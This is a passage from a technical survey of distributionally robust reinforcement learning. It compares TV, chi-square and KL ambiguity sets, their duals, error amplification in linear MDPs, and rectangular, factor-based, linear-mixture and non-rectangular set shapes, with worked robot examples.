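With a TV radius of 0.2, the adversary can move up to 0.2 of the probability. It lowers the mean most by moving all 0.2 from the best outcome to the worst. The probabilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the mean falls to $1.6+3=4.6$. With a radius of 0.6, the adversary moves all 0.5 of the best outcome's probability to the worst outcome, along with 0.1 from the middle one. The probabilities become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the mean is 1.2.

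| Ball | Fallen (0) | Off balance (4) | Steady (10) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 6.6 |
| TV, $\rho=0.2$ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4.6 |
| Chi-square, $\rho=0.2$ | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 5.0 |
| KL, $\rho=0.2$ | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 4.3 |
| TV, $\rho=0.6$ | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.2 |

Unlike the TV adversary, the chi-square and KL adversaries multiply each nominal probability by a factor that shrinks as the value rises, so the middle outcome also gains probability. The factor falls linearly for chi-square and exponentially for KL.

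### Turning the search over distributions into a search over one number

With three outcomes the adversary's problem is easy. With a million states it is a search over a million probabilities, and the robust Bellman equation repeats it at every step. Duality reduces each search to a single number. The idea is to drop the limit on distance and charge the adversary a price $\lambda$ for each unit of it:

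$$\inf_{D(P,P^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[V]\;=\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\inf_{P}\big(\mathbb E_P[V]+\lambda D(P,P^0)\big)-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

Any $\lambda \ge 0$ gives a valid lower bound, because the penalty for a distribution inside the ball is at most $\lambda\rho$, and the last term subtracts that amount. Convexity guarantees that for $\rho>0$ the best $\lambda$ makes the bound exact. This is useful because the inner problem, where the adversary may choose any distribution, has an explicit solution in terms of averages under $P^0$. Tang and colleagues derive these solutions for all three divergences.

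For TV, moving a unit of probability from value $v$ to the lowest value $V_{\min}$ costs the adversary $\lambda$ and lowers the mean by $v-V_{\min}$. The adversary therefore moves everything whose value exceeds $V_{\min}+\lambda$, and in the total each of those outcomes counts as exactly $V_{\min}+\lambda$. Call that ceiling $\alpha$ and write $[V]_\alpha=\min\{V,\alpha\}$ for the value function clipped at it. The dual is then

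$$\inf_{D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[V]=\max_{\alpha\in[V_{\min},V_{\max}]}\Big\{\mathbb E_{P^0}[V]_\alpha-\rho\,(\alpha-V_{\min})\Big\}.$$

In the example, $V_{\min}=0$, and the clipped mean is $1.6+0.5\alpha$ for $\alpha$ between 4 and 10. At $\rho=0.2$ the objective on that range is $1.6+0.3\alpha$, which rises to 4.6 at $\alpha=10$, as before. At $\rho=0.6$ it is $1.6-0.1\alpha$ on that range and $0.3\alpha$ below it, so the maximum is 1.2, at $\alpha=4$. Raising the ceiling $\alpha$ slightly adds the increase times the nominal probability of exceeding the ceiling, and subtracts the increase times $\rho$. The best ceiling is therefore the level that the nominal outcome exceeds with probability about $\rho$, and outcomes above it lose all their probability in the worst case.

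Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this dual to Iyengar's 2005 paper, along with the one for chi-square:

$$\inf_{D_{\chi^2}(P,P^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[V]=\max_{\alpha\in[V_{\min},V_{\max}]}\Big\{\mathbb E_{P^0}[V]_\alpha-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{P^0}([V]_\alpha)}\Big\}.$$

The worst case is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In the example the variance is $56.4-6.6^2=12.84$. With no clipping, at $\alpha=10$, the worst case is $6.6-\sqrt{0.2\times12.84}\approx5.0$. Clipping matters at larger radii. At $\rho=4$ the unclipped formula gives $6.6-2\times3.58=-0.57$, which is lower than any outcome. This happens because the formula amounts to giving the best outcome a negative probability. Clipping at about 4.5 corrects this and gives 1.24.

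For KL, the adversary's best response to a price $\lambda$ is to multiply each probability by $e^{-V/\lambda}$ and rescale. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give the resulting dual as

$$\inf_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P,P^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[V]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{P^0}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

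The exponential gives low-value outcomes most of the weight in the average, and their share grows as $\lambda$ shrinks. At $\rho=0.2$, the objective rises from 3.30 at $\lambda=2$ to a peak of 4.30 near $\lambda=5.7$, then falls to 3.94 at $\lambda=10$.

A designer can also fix $\lambda$ in advance and solve only the inner problem, as Tang and colleagues do, so that the adversary faces a penalty instead of a hard limit. This removes the search entirely for TV and KL, but not for chi-square. However, a TV penalty gives only coarse control over the adversary. In the example, the adversary moves the whole 0.5 of probability from the best outcome for any $\lambda$ between 4 and 10 and moves nothing for any $\lambda$ above 10, so no penalty singles out the distribution that a ball of radius 0.2 produces.

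### Equal radii are different amounts of change

A radius of 0.2 means something different for each distance, so the table above does not show that KL is the most pessimistic distance and chi-square the least. At that radius, the KL adversary moved 0.28 of the probability away from the best outcome, the chi-square adversary 0.21 and the TV adversary 0.20.

The differences are largest for rare events. TV distance depends on the absolute change in a probability, and the other two depend heavily on the relative change. Here is what it takes to raise the probability of a fall by 0.1 when the only other outcome is staying upright:

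| Change in fall probability | TV | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 to 0.101 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.37 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.10 | infinite | infinite |

A chi-square ball of radius 0.2 easily contains the first change but is far too small to contain the second. An engineer who thinks the simulator is roughly right about common events but may badly understate rare ones should therefore be wary of a small chi-square ball. TV may be too conservative for an engineer who trusts the rare-event rates to within a factor of about two, because a TV ball of radius 0.1 allows a rate of 0.001 to grow about a hundredfold.

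The distances also have different ranges. TV never exceeds 1, while chi-square and KL have no upper limit. In the three-outcome example, the worst-case mean reaches zero at a radius of 0.9 for TV, 9 for chi-square and $\log 10\approx2.3$ for KL, and increasing the radius further changes nothing. Wang and colleagues proved the general version for KL in 2026. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, the adversary can force any transition that the nominal model allows, and the problem becomes finding the policy whose worst possible path is best.

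Papers also differ in how they define TV. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* omits the factor of one half from its definition, which would double every radius, but then uses the dual for the definition that includes it. Anyone who copies a radius from a published experiment should check the formula in the code.

### States that the nominal model never reaches

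As the last row of the table shows, a TV ball can include transitions that are impossible in the simulator. A chi-square or KL ball of any finite radius contains only reweightings of transitions that are already possible there, because both divergences depend on the ratio $P/P^0$ and are infinite if $P$ gives positive probability to a state that has none under $P^0$.

Suppose instead that the robot never falls in the simulator and is off balance or steady with probability 0.5 each, so the nominal mean is 7. The KL and chi-square worst cases cannot drop below 4 at any radius. A TV ball of radius 0.2 allows 0.2 of the probability to move from "steady" to "fallen", which gives a worst case of $0.5\times4+0.3\times10=5$. If the designer restricts the TV ball to states that the simulator reaches, that probability has to move to "off balance", and the worst case is 5.8.

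The right behaviour depends on which failures the engineers fear. If the simulator leaves out a failure, only the unrestricted TV ball protects against it. But nominal data contain no information about the missing failure state, and the section on learning by interaction shows how severely this can impair learning.

It also creates a computational problem, because the TV dual contains $V_{\min}$, the minimum of the value function over all states, including states absent from the data. When there are infinitely many states and the estimated value function has no shape that makes it easy to minimize, finding $V_{\min}$ can be harder than the rest of the calculation.

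The standard remedy is to assume a fail state $s_f$. It pays no reward and the process never leaves it, so $V(s_f)=0$ under every policy. Since rewards are non-negative, no state can be worse. The minimum is then known without any search, and the dual shortens to

$$\inf_{D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[V]=\max_{\alpha\in[0,H]}\big\{\mathbb E_{P^0}[V]_\alpha-\rho\alpha\big\}.$$

Liu and Xu showed in 2024 that any linear MDP can accommodate the fail-state assumption, which they took from Panaganti and colleagues. They add one feature, equal to 1 at the fail state and 0 elsewhere, and one factor distribution with all its probability on $s_f$. The assumption is realistic for problems involving a robot that can collapse or a patient who can die.

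Adding a fail state where none exists changes the problem. In the modified example, which has no fallen state, the worst case at radius 0.2 is 5.8. Adding a fail state that the robot never visits lowers it to 5, because the adversary can now move probability to a worse state. Assuming that a fail state exists means the learner needs no data from outside the states that the nominal model reaches, because some worst distribution sends all the moved probability to a state of known value. The TV ball still contains distributions that go outside those states, so *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* is not strictly right to treat the assumption as a way to keep TV balls within them.

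### What each dual does to a regression error

In a linear MDP, the learner estimates the averages in the dual, one for each factor, by the ridge regression described in the background section. The regression target is $[V(s')]_\alpha$ for TV and $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ for KL. Chi-square needs two regressions, one for $[V(s')]_\alpha$ and one for its square.

Under TV, computing the worst case does not amplify estimation error. Let $\hat z_i(\alpha)$ be the estimated clipped mean for factor $i$. The estimated worst-case value of that factor is the maximum over $\alpha$ of $\hat z_i(\alpha)-\rho\alpha$. If every $\hat z_i(\alpha)$ is within $e$ of its true value, so is the maximum, because the dual objective is linear in the clipped mean and taking a maximum cannot enlarge an error.

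The search is also manageable. Regression weights can be negative, so the estimated objective need not be concave, but it is piecewise linear in $\alpha$ and its slope changes only at the values of observed next states. Checking those values and the two endpoints finds the exact maximum. Liu and Xu's 2025 work on linear mixtures suggests Nelder–Mead, a general-purpose search heuristic, for all three duals. Tang and colleagues point out that such searches require a lot of computation when the learner must repeat them for every feature and step.

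KL adds a logarithm. Let $m=\mathbb E_{P^0}[e^{-V/\lambda}]$ and suppose the regression misses it by a small amount $e$. Then

$$\big|\lambda\log(m+e)-\lambda\log m\big|\approx\frac{\lambda\,|e|}{m}\le\lambda e^{H/\lambda}\,|e|,$$

because $V\le H$ implies $m\ge e^{-H/\lambda}$. A small average therefore turns a small error into a large one. How large the factor $e^{H/\lambda}$ gets depends on which $\lambda$ solves the dual, and that value shrinks as the radius grows. In the three-outcome example with $H=10$:

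| KL radius | Best $\lambda$ | $e^{H/\lambda}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 34,000 |

The chi-square worst case involves the square root of a variance. Estimating that variance requires regression on squared values, which range up to $H^2$, so the regression errors are on a larger scale. The square root is also steep near zero, so if the true variance is 0 and the estimate is 0.01, the standard deviation is off by 0.1.

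Backward induction can then compound the error, since the estimate from one step becomes the regression target for the step before. In 2024 Liu and Xu estimated the possible amplification in online learning. One logarithm could amplify an error by a factor of order $e^{H}$, and $H$ of them in succession could add a term of order $e^{H^2}$ to the regret bound. For chi-square, they estimated amplification of order $H$ per step and $H^H$ in total. At $H=10$, the totals are about $10^{43}$ with the logarithm and $10^{10}$ with chi-square. They built their algorithm on TV for this reason.

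The argument concerns what known proofs can guarantee. It does not show that learning with KL or chi-square balls is impossible, or even that the compounding occurs in practice. Once the algorithm clips its estimates to the possible range, none can be wrong by more than $H$. A factor like $e^{H^2}$ therefore means that the guarantee is no better than this trivial bound until the data set is extremely large.

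Later bounds suggest that the chi-square estimate was too pessimistic. For offline learning with linear mixtures, Liu and Xu proved in 2025 that suboptimality grows with the horizon as $\sqrt\rho H^3+H^2$ under chi-square and as $H^2$ under TV. The extra factor under chi-square is $1+\sqrt\rho H$, far smaller than $H^H$. The penalised version that Tang and colleagues analysed in 2024 has a similar extra factor, of order $1+H/\lambda$. These results show that compounding is not inherent to the divergence, but neither covers online learning with $d$-rectangular chi-square balls, the case that the 2024 remark addressed.

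For KL, the exponential has been harder to remove from linear models. Both of these papers avoid $e^{H^2}$ but retain $e^{H/\lambda}$. In the penalised version, the designer picks $\lambda$ and so at least knows how large the factor is. With a ball, the optimisation determines $\lambda$, and the proofs have to assume that it stays above some positive number. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this assumption for every possible next-state distribution. Read literally, the assumption fails when the next state is certain, because the dual objective is then $V(s')-\lambda\rho$, which is largest at $\lambda=0$. The assumption could be limited to the distributions that arise in a given problem, but Tang and colleagues object that a practitioner has no good way to check this weaker version or to find the lower limit on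 $\lambda$.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (December 2025) does give a KL regret bound for linear models with no exponential in $H$, but it too assumes a lower limit on the dual variable. More seriously, the bound is proportional to the radius $\rho$, so it approaches zero as $\rho$ does. At radius zero the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, where every algorithm has regret on some problem. A term must be missing, at least for small radii, so the result is weak evidence that the exponential dependence has been removed.

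Tabular problems provide better evidence. In the three-outcome example, the worst outcome has value 0 and probability 0.1, so $m$ is at least 0.1 for every $\lambda$. Dividing by $m$ therefore magnifies an error at most tenfold, even at radius 2, where the general bound allows a factor of 34,000. The same reasoning works whenever the worst reachable state has probability at least $p_{\min}$, provided we measure values relative to the lowest reachable value. A table by Wang and colleagues shows that early tabular bounds were exponential in the effective horizon, the discounted counterpart of $H$, while later ones contain powers of $1/p_{\min}$ instead. For example, the bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is proportional to $1/p_{\min}$ and to the fourth power of the effective horizon. Some dependence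 on $1/p_{\min}$ is unavoidable at larger radii, where the lower bounds of Wang and colleagues also contain it.

The exchange does not carry over easily to linear models. In a continuous state space there may be no positive $p_{\min}$, and regression makes a small $m$ hard to estimate. A tabular learner estimates $m$ for each state-action pair from that pair's own transitions, so when all the next states are good, both $m$ and its sampling noise are tiny. Regression spreads noise across factors, so a factor with a true $m$ of 0.00003 can receive an error of 0.01 from transitions that other factors generated. The estimate may even be negative, in which case it has no logarithm. Tang and colleagues replace any estimate below $e^{-H/\lambda}$ with that value, which keeps the logarithm defined but does not make the estimate more accurate.

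## Choosing the shape of the ambiguity set

Two ambiguity sets can use the same distance and the same radius and still give different worst cases, because they differ in which parts of the model the adversary may change independently. The shape also decides whether backward induction finds the worst case and whether the robust Q-function stays linear in the features. These are the main options, where a "search" means the one-number maximisation from the previous section:

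| Set | What the adversary may vary | Backward induction | Cost of the worst case | Knowledge the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(s,a)$-rectangular | The next-state distribution, separately for each state-action pair | Works | One search per pair and step | None beyond the nominal model |
| $s$-rectangular | The distributions for all actions in a state, jointly | Works for convex sets, but the best policy may have to randomise | A joint problem over all actions in each state | How errors in different actions are related |
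| $d$-rectangular | Each factor distribution | Works if rewards do not depend on the next state | One search per factor and step | The features $\phi$ |
| Linear mixture | The weights on known kernels, separately for each pair | Works | One search per pair and step, plus an average under every known kernel | The candidate kernels |
| Non-rectangular | The whole kernel, under constraints that link states | Fails in general | NP-hard in general | The constraints themselves |

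### Separate choices for each pair or each state

The $(s,a)$-rectangular set is the natural default when the designer knows nothing about how errors in different parts of the model are related. After observing the state and action, the adversary picks any next-state distribution within $\rho$ of the nominal one. Its choice at one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choices at others, so backward induction works and at least one optimal policy is deterministic. But the set can include kernels that no real environment would have, such as one in which the floor is slick whenever the robot uses its fast gait and dry whenever it uses its slow one.

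An $s$-rectangular set rules out some of these combinations. The adversary picks the distributions for all actions in a state together, before learning which action the policy has drawn. Suppose an obstacle blocks one of two corridors, so the left is clear with unknown probability $p$ and the right with probability $1-p$, and getting through is worth 1. A robot that tosses a coin gets through half the time whatever $p$ is, so its guaranteed value is $1/2$. In the $(s,a)$-rectangular version, the adversary can set $p=0$ for the left corridor and $p=1$ for the right, which blocks both and reduces the guaranteed value to 0. Grand-Clément uses a problem of this form to show that a good robust policy may have to randomise.

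Randomising has drawbacks. The worst-case distributions now depend on how often the policy takes each action, so a learner cannot compute robust Q-values one action at a time. The best action probabilities can also be irrational even when the rewards are whole numbers. Grand-Clément gives a problem with two states and two actions in which the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3-1$. A doctor would also have trouble explaining to a patient why they chose the treatment at random.

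### Why $d$-rectangular sets keep Q-functions linear

In a $d$-rectangular set, the adversary chooses factor distributions, and the features determine how these combine into the transition distribution at each state-action pair. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, called this condition $r$-rectangularity, where $r$ is the number of factors. Their motivating example is a patient whose changes in health depend on a few common causes, such as genetics and demographics, so that an error in one transition probability tends to come with errors in others. They gave an efficient algorithm for finding the best robust policy, whereas earlier work by Goh and colleagues could only evaluate a fixed policy. Liu and Xu credit a 2022 paper by Ma and colleagues with introducing the idea to linear MDPs.

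To prove linearity, fix a step $h$ and let $V$ be the robust value function of the next step. Any kernel in the set has the form $\sum_i\phi_i(s,a)\mu_i$ with $D(\mu_i,\mu_{h,i}^0)\le\rho$ for every $i$. As in the nominal model, the average of $V$ is then a weighted sum over the factors:

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}[V(s')]=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\mathbb E_{\mu_i}[V].$$

Now let $w_i$ be the lowest average that the adversary can reach with factor $i$ alone:

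$$w_i=\inf_{D(\mu_i,\mu_{h,i}^0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_{\mu_i}[V].$$

The features are non-negative, so replacing each average by its minimum can only lower the sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\mathbb E_{\mu_i}[V]\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,w_i .$$

The adversary can reach the right-hand side, or come arbitrarily close to it, because no constraint links one factor to another and all $d$ minimisations can succeed at once. Adding the linear reward gives

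$$Q_h^\rho(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle+\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,w_i=\langle\phi(s,a),\,\theta_h+w\rangle .$$

The vector $w$ depends on $V$ and on the step, but not on $s$ or $a$. The argument does not require $V$ to be linear, so it applies at every step and to every policy. The same factors are worst at every state-action pair, and together they form a single kernel in the set, as the robust Bellman equation requires. With $d=10$ and $H=20$, planning takes 200 searches, regardless of the number of states.

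With a ball around each state-action pair, this argument fails. Take TV distance and a fail state, so that the dual from the previous section applies, and write $z_i(\alpha)=\mathbb E_{\mu_{h,i}^0}[V]_\alpha$ for the clipped mean under factor $i$. The two worst-case averages are

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\max_{\alpha}\{z_i(\alpha)-\rho\alpha\}}_{d\text{-rectangular}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,z_i(\alpha)-\rho\alpha\Big\}}_{\text{ball around the pair}} .$$

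In the $d$-rectangular set, each factor has its own ceiling $\alpha$, and we maximise over each ceiling before averaging over the factors. All factors share one ceiling in the ball, so we average first and then maximise. The best shared ceiling depends on $\phi(s,a)$, so the result is a maximum over many linear functions of the features, which is convex but usually not linear.

### An example with two factors

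In this example, two equally weighted factors generate the three outcomes, worth 0, 4 and 10, from the previous section. The TV radius is 0.2.

| Distribution | Fallen (0) | Off balance (4) | Steady (10) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1, nominal | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 6.6 |
| Factor 1, worst case | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4.6 |
| Factor 2, nominal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Factor 2, worst case | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 |
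| Equal mixture, nominal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 4.2 |
| Equal mixture, $d$-rectangular worst case | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Equal mixture, $(s,a)$-rectangular worst case | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.2 |

Both adversaries move 0.2 of the mixture's probability to "fallen". With the ball, all of it comes from "steady", which lowers the expected value by $0.2\times10=2$. In the $d$-rectangular set, the adversary has to move 0.2 within each factor. The second factor has only 0.1 on "steady", so the other 0.1 must come from "off balance", where moving probability lowers the expected value less. Averaged over the two factors, 0.15 comes from "steady" and 0.05 from "off balance", so the expected value falls by 1.7.

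The dual gives the same result. The best ceiling is 10 for the first factor and 4 for the second, but the ball requires the same ceiling for both, which is 10. At that ceiling the second factor contributes $1.8-0.2\times10=-0.2$ instead of 0.4, and the average of 4.6 and $-0.2$ is 2.2.

The $d$-rectangular worst case is linear in the weight $x$ on the first factor and equals $0.4+4.2x$. With the ball, the worst case is only piecewise linear in $x$. It equals $0.4+2.4x$ up to $x=0.25$ and $4.8x-0.2$ after that. The slope changes at $x=0.25$ because the mixture there has exactly 0.2 on "steady".

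At equal radius, the ball's worst case is never the higher of the two. Every f-divergence is jointly convex, which means that mixing two pairs of distributions with the same weights cannot increase the average distance between them:

$$D\Big(\sum_i\phi_i\mu_i,\;\sum_i\phi_i\mu_i^0\Big)\;\le\;\sum_i\phi_i\,D(\mu_i,\mu_i^0)\;\le\;\rho .$$

Each distribution that the $d$-rectangular set allows at a state-action pair therefore also lies in the ball of radius $\rho$ around that pair's nominal distribution, so the minimum over the ball is no higher than the minimum over the $d$-rectangular set. This holds for TV, chi-square and KL. The two minima can be equal, as they are at a TV radius of 0.1, where both factors have enough probability on "steady" to supply all the probability that is moved, and both sets give 3.2.

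Part of the difference arises because equal radii produce sets of different sizes. A ball of radius 0.17 also gives 2.5 in this example, so the comparison does not show that $d$-rectangular sets offer the same protection with less conservatism. It is better to choose the shape based on which kernels the real environment could plausibly have, and then choose a radius to suit that shape, as a later section discusses.

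### What sharing the factors gains

Grand-Clément's 2026 notes compare a factor-based set with its $(s,a)$-rectangular extension, in which the adversary may choose different factors for each state-action pair. If rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case value in both. The linearity proof shows that the same factors are worst everywhere, so the adversary gains nothing by varying them. This calls for a correction to Goyal and Grand-Clément's argument that rectangular sets are too conservative because the adversary can perturb each state independently, and that shared factors prevent this.

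The link between states therefore does not reduce pessimism. In the example, the worst case would still be 2.5 if the adversary could change factors from pair to pair. A $d$-rectangular set improves on a ball only because it allows a smaller range of distributions at each pair. It cannot exclude kernels in which several things go wrong at once.

Goyal and Grand-Clément found an advantage for factor-based sets in experiments on two example problems. They obtained factors and weights from the estimated nominal kernel by non-negative matrix factorisation, and compared the resulting robust policy with one for an $s$-rectangular set. The performance of the policy optimised for the nominal model deteriorated significantly under small changes in the parameters. The factor-based policy had better worst-case reward, nominal reward and empirical performance than the $s$-rectangular one. The gain in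 nominal reward is more informative than the gain in worst-case reward, because a policy optimised for the factor set has the best worst case over that set by definition. The nominal gain suggests that the $s$-rectangular policy protected against kernels that did not matter. However, two problems are a small sample, and any comparison between shapes depends on how the experimenter matches the sizes of the sets.

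The factor structure also allows the optimal robust policy to be deterministic, which $s$-rectangular sets do not guarantee. This policy is optimal in the ordinary, non-robust sense for one particular kernel in the set. Evaluating a policy takes little computation because the adversary's problem is a decision process whose states are the $r$ factors.

The original papers on factor-based sets claimed tractability, which holds only when rewards do not depend on the next state. If the reward is $r(s,a,s')$, the adversary has to minimise the average of $r(s,a,s')+V(s')$, which is a different function of $s'$ for each state-action pair. The worst factor for one pair may be harmless for another, so the adversary can no longer minimise for all pairs at once. Grand-Clément proved in 2026 that evaluating a policy with such rewards is NP-hard even with a single factor, by encoding the search for the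 largest group of mutually connected nodes in a network. The notes credit ChatGPT with finding the proof.

Some extensions keep the good properties. Grand-Clément notes that backward induction still works if the adversary may also vary the feature weights separately for each pair. The set could then give the wet and dry floors from an earlier section different fall probabilities despite their identical features. However, linearity is lost, because the worst weights at a pair are not in general a linear function of $\phi(s,a)$. In 2024, Grand-Clément and colleagues proposed combining a factor-based set for states believed to share factors with an $s$-rectangular set for the rest.

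### Linear-mixture sets

A linear mixture reverses the roles in a linear MDP, combining $d$ known candidate kernels $\phi_1(\cdot|s,a),\dots,\phi_d(\cdot|s,a)$ with unknown weights. In the 2025 framework of Liu and Xu, the nominal kernel is

$$P_h^0(\cdot\,|\,s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\theta_{h,i}^0\,\phi_i(\cdot\,|\,s,a),$$

where the weights $\theta_h^0$ are non-negative and sum to one. The ambiguity set is a ball around the weights:

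$$\mathcal U^\rho(s,a;\theta_h^0)=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^d\theta_i\,\phi_i(\cdot\,|\,s,a)\;:\;D(\theta,\theta_h^0)\le\rho\Big\}.$$

The nominal weights are the same at every state-action pair, but the adversary may choose different weights at each pair. Backward induction depends on this freedom. It fails in the earlier example because the unknown number $p$ acts as a mixing weight shared by two states.

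Suppose the two candidates are a dry floor, where the fast gait fails with probability 0.05, and a wet floor, where it fails with probability 0.15. The simulator mixes them equally, so the nominal failure probability is 0.1. With a TV radius of 0.2, the adversary can change the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, which raises the failure probability to 0.12. A ball of the same radius around the next-state distribution would allow a failure probability of 0.3. The mixture set can't allow more than 0.15 at any radius, which is sensible if every real floor lies between these two but dangerous if some floors are icy.

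At equal TV radius, the mixture set lies inside the ball around the nominal distribution at each state-action pair. Changing the weights by $\theta-\theta^0$ changes the probability of each next state by $\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)\phi_i(s'|s,a)$, so by the triangle inequality the total change in the distribution is at most the total change in the weights. Liu and Xu give an example with three next states and two equally weighted candidates, $(0.7,0.1,0.2)$ and $(0.1,0.7,0.2)$, which make the nominal distribution $(0.4,0.4,0.2)$. The mixture set is a line segment, because the third probability is 0.2 under every mixture. The smallest TV ball that covers this segment has radius $0.6\rho$ and also contains distributions that change the third probability. Liu and Xu give the radius as $0.8\rho$, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.

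The comparison with $d$-rectangular sets is less clear because linear MDPs and linear mixtures are different problem classes, and neither contains the other. Liu and Xu illustrate a case with three next states and two factors in which any $d$-rectangular set that contains the mixture set is strictly larger. They caution that such cases do not show that linear mixtures are always better or always less conservative, and that a direct comparison is unfair because the two sets require different prior knowledge.

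A $d$-rectangular set can also be less conservative than a set on the weights. Suppose the candidate distributions are "stay upright" and "fall", with weights 0.9 and 0.1. A TV radius of 0.2 on the weights allows a fall probability of 0.3. A $d$-rectangular set with the same radius and the same two distributions as factors allows only $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$.

For learning from a log of $K$ episodes, Liu and Xu proved these bounds on suboptimality in 2025, up to constants and logarithms:

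| Distance between weights | Bound on suboptimality |
|---|---|
| TV | $dH^2C/\sqrt K$ |
| Chi-square | $d\,(H^2+\sqrt\rho\,H^3)\,C/\sqrt K$ |
| KL | $dH^2\,C\,e^{H/\underline\lambda}/(\rho\sqrt K)$ |

Here $C$ measures how poorly the logged data cover what the best robust policy would encounter under its worst-case kernel, and $\underline\lambda$ is an assumed lower bound on the KL dual variable. All three bounds also assume a minimum probability for every next state reachable under the nominal model, and they depend on this minimum only logarithmically. The TV bound has the same powers of $d$ and $H$ as an earlier bound for ordinary linear mixtures. For $H=20$ and $\rho=0.2$, the chi-square bound is about ten times the TV bound, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about a hundred times as many episodes. This comparison is rough because the definition of $C$ differs between distances.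 The KL bound goes to infinity as $\rho$ goes to zero, even though the problem then reduces to non-robust reinforcement learning, so the bound must be loose for small $\rho$.

The algorithm behind these bounds estimates the weights by regressing which next state occurred on its probability under each candidate. It then searches for the policy with the highest value under the worst-case weights in a confidence region and the worst-case perturbation around them. Liu and Xu have no efficient way to do this search, so their experiments used backward induction with the estimated weights instead, which the bounds do not cover.

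The experiments used a problem with five states, 16 actions and three steps, with logs of 500 episodes. As the test environment moved away from the simulator, the ordinary policies lost reward quickly, and under large changes every robust policy did better. This supports robust training in general more than the theory of these sets, because the test environments in the main experiment put weight on a candidate whose nominal weight was zero. No KL or chi-square ball around the true weights contains such an environment at any radius, so the guarantee does not explain why the robust policies did better.

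Liu and Xu leave open how errors in the candidate kernels affect a robust policy and how to construct good candidates for a complex simulator.

### Sets that link different states

An engineer may have knowledge that fits none of these shapes, for example that the floor is equally slippery everywhere, or that only a few things go wrong in any one run. Constraints like these link the adversary's choices in different states, so the general hardness result applies. It applies even when the ambiguity set is convex. The NP-hardness proof in the background section uses a convex polytope, and the difficulty comes from a constraint on the total probability of entering each state, which links the transitions out of all the other states.

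Linking the steps of a run can also make memory valuable. If the obstacle in the two-corridor example never moves and the robot has to get past it repeatedly, a robot that tosses a coin each time succeeds half the time, while one that remembers its first attempt succeeds every time after that. In Grand-Clément's version of the problem, with a discount factor of 0.9, the coin toss guarantees a value of 2.4 and memory raises this to 4.3. Robust backward induction finds only the coin toss because it lets the adversary move the obstacle before each attempt.

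One tractable way to link states is to limit how often the adversary can depart from the nominal kernel. The "lightning does not strike twice" model allows at most $k$ departures in a run. Suppose that the fast gait fails with probability 0.1 on an ordinary step and 0.3 on a bad one. The probability that the robot stays upright for 20 steps is 0.12 in the nominal model, 0.0008 if every step can be bad, and 0.07 if at most two steps can be bad.

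Backward induction works again once the state includes the number of departures so far, which multiplies the number of states by $k+1$. A generalisation called $k$-rectangularity covers other limits of this kind. But Grand-Clément points out that the decision maker must know how many departures have already happened. A robot that slips, for example, cannot tell whether that step was a departure or an ordinary step with bad luck.

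A different approach gives the adversary one budget for the whole kernel, so perturbing one state leaves less for the others. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study the set of kernels with $\|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta$, where $\hat P$ is the nominal kernel and the norm is taken over all entries of $P-\hat P$ together. In their decomposition, the adversary first divides the budget among state-action pairs, giving $b_{sa}$ to each with $\|b\|_p\le\beta$, and then solves an ordinary $(s,a)$-rectangular problem with radii $b_{sa}$.

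For each division, the worst kernel has the simple form $\hat P-bk^\top$, where $k$ is a single direction in which probability leaves some next states for others. This gives a formula for the robust return of a policy $\pi$ in terms of nominal quantities alone:

$$J_{\mathcal U}^\pi=J^\pi-\max_{b,k}\frac{\gamma\,L(k)\,F(b)}{1+\gamma\,G(b,k)}.$$

Here $J^\pi$ is the nominal return and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $L(k)$ is the value lost per unit of perturbation in the direction $k$, and $F(b)$ is the sum of the budget over states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one. The denominator corrects for the perturbation's effect on which states the policy visits later. $G(b,k)$ has the same form as $L(k)$, but its value function is computed from the budget $b$ instead of the reward. The adversary thus uses most of the budget in states the policy visits often.

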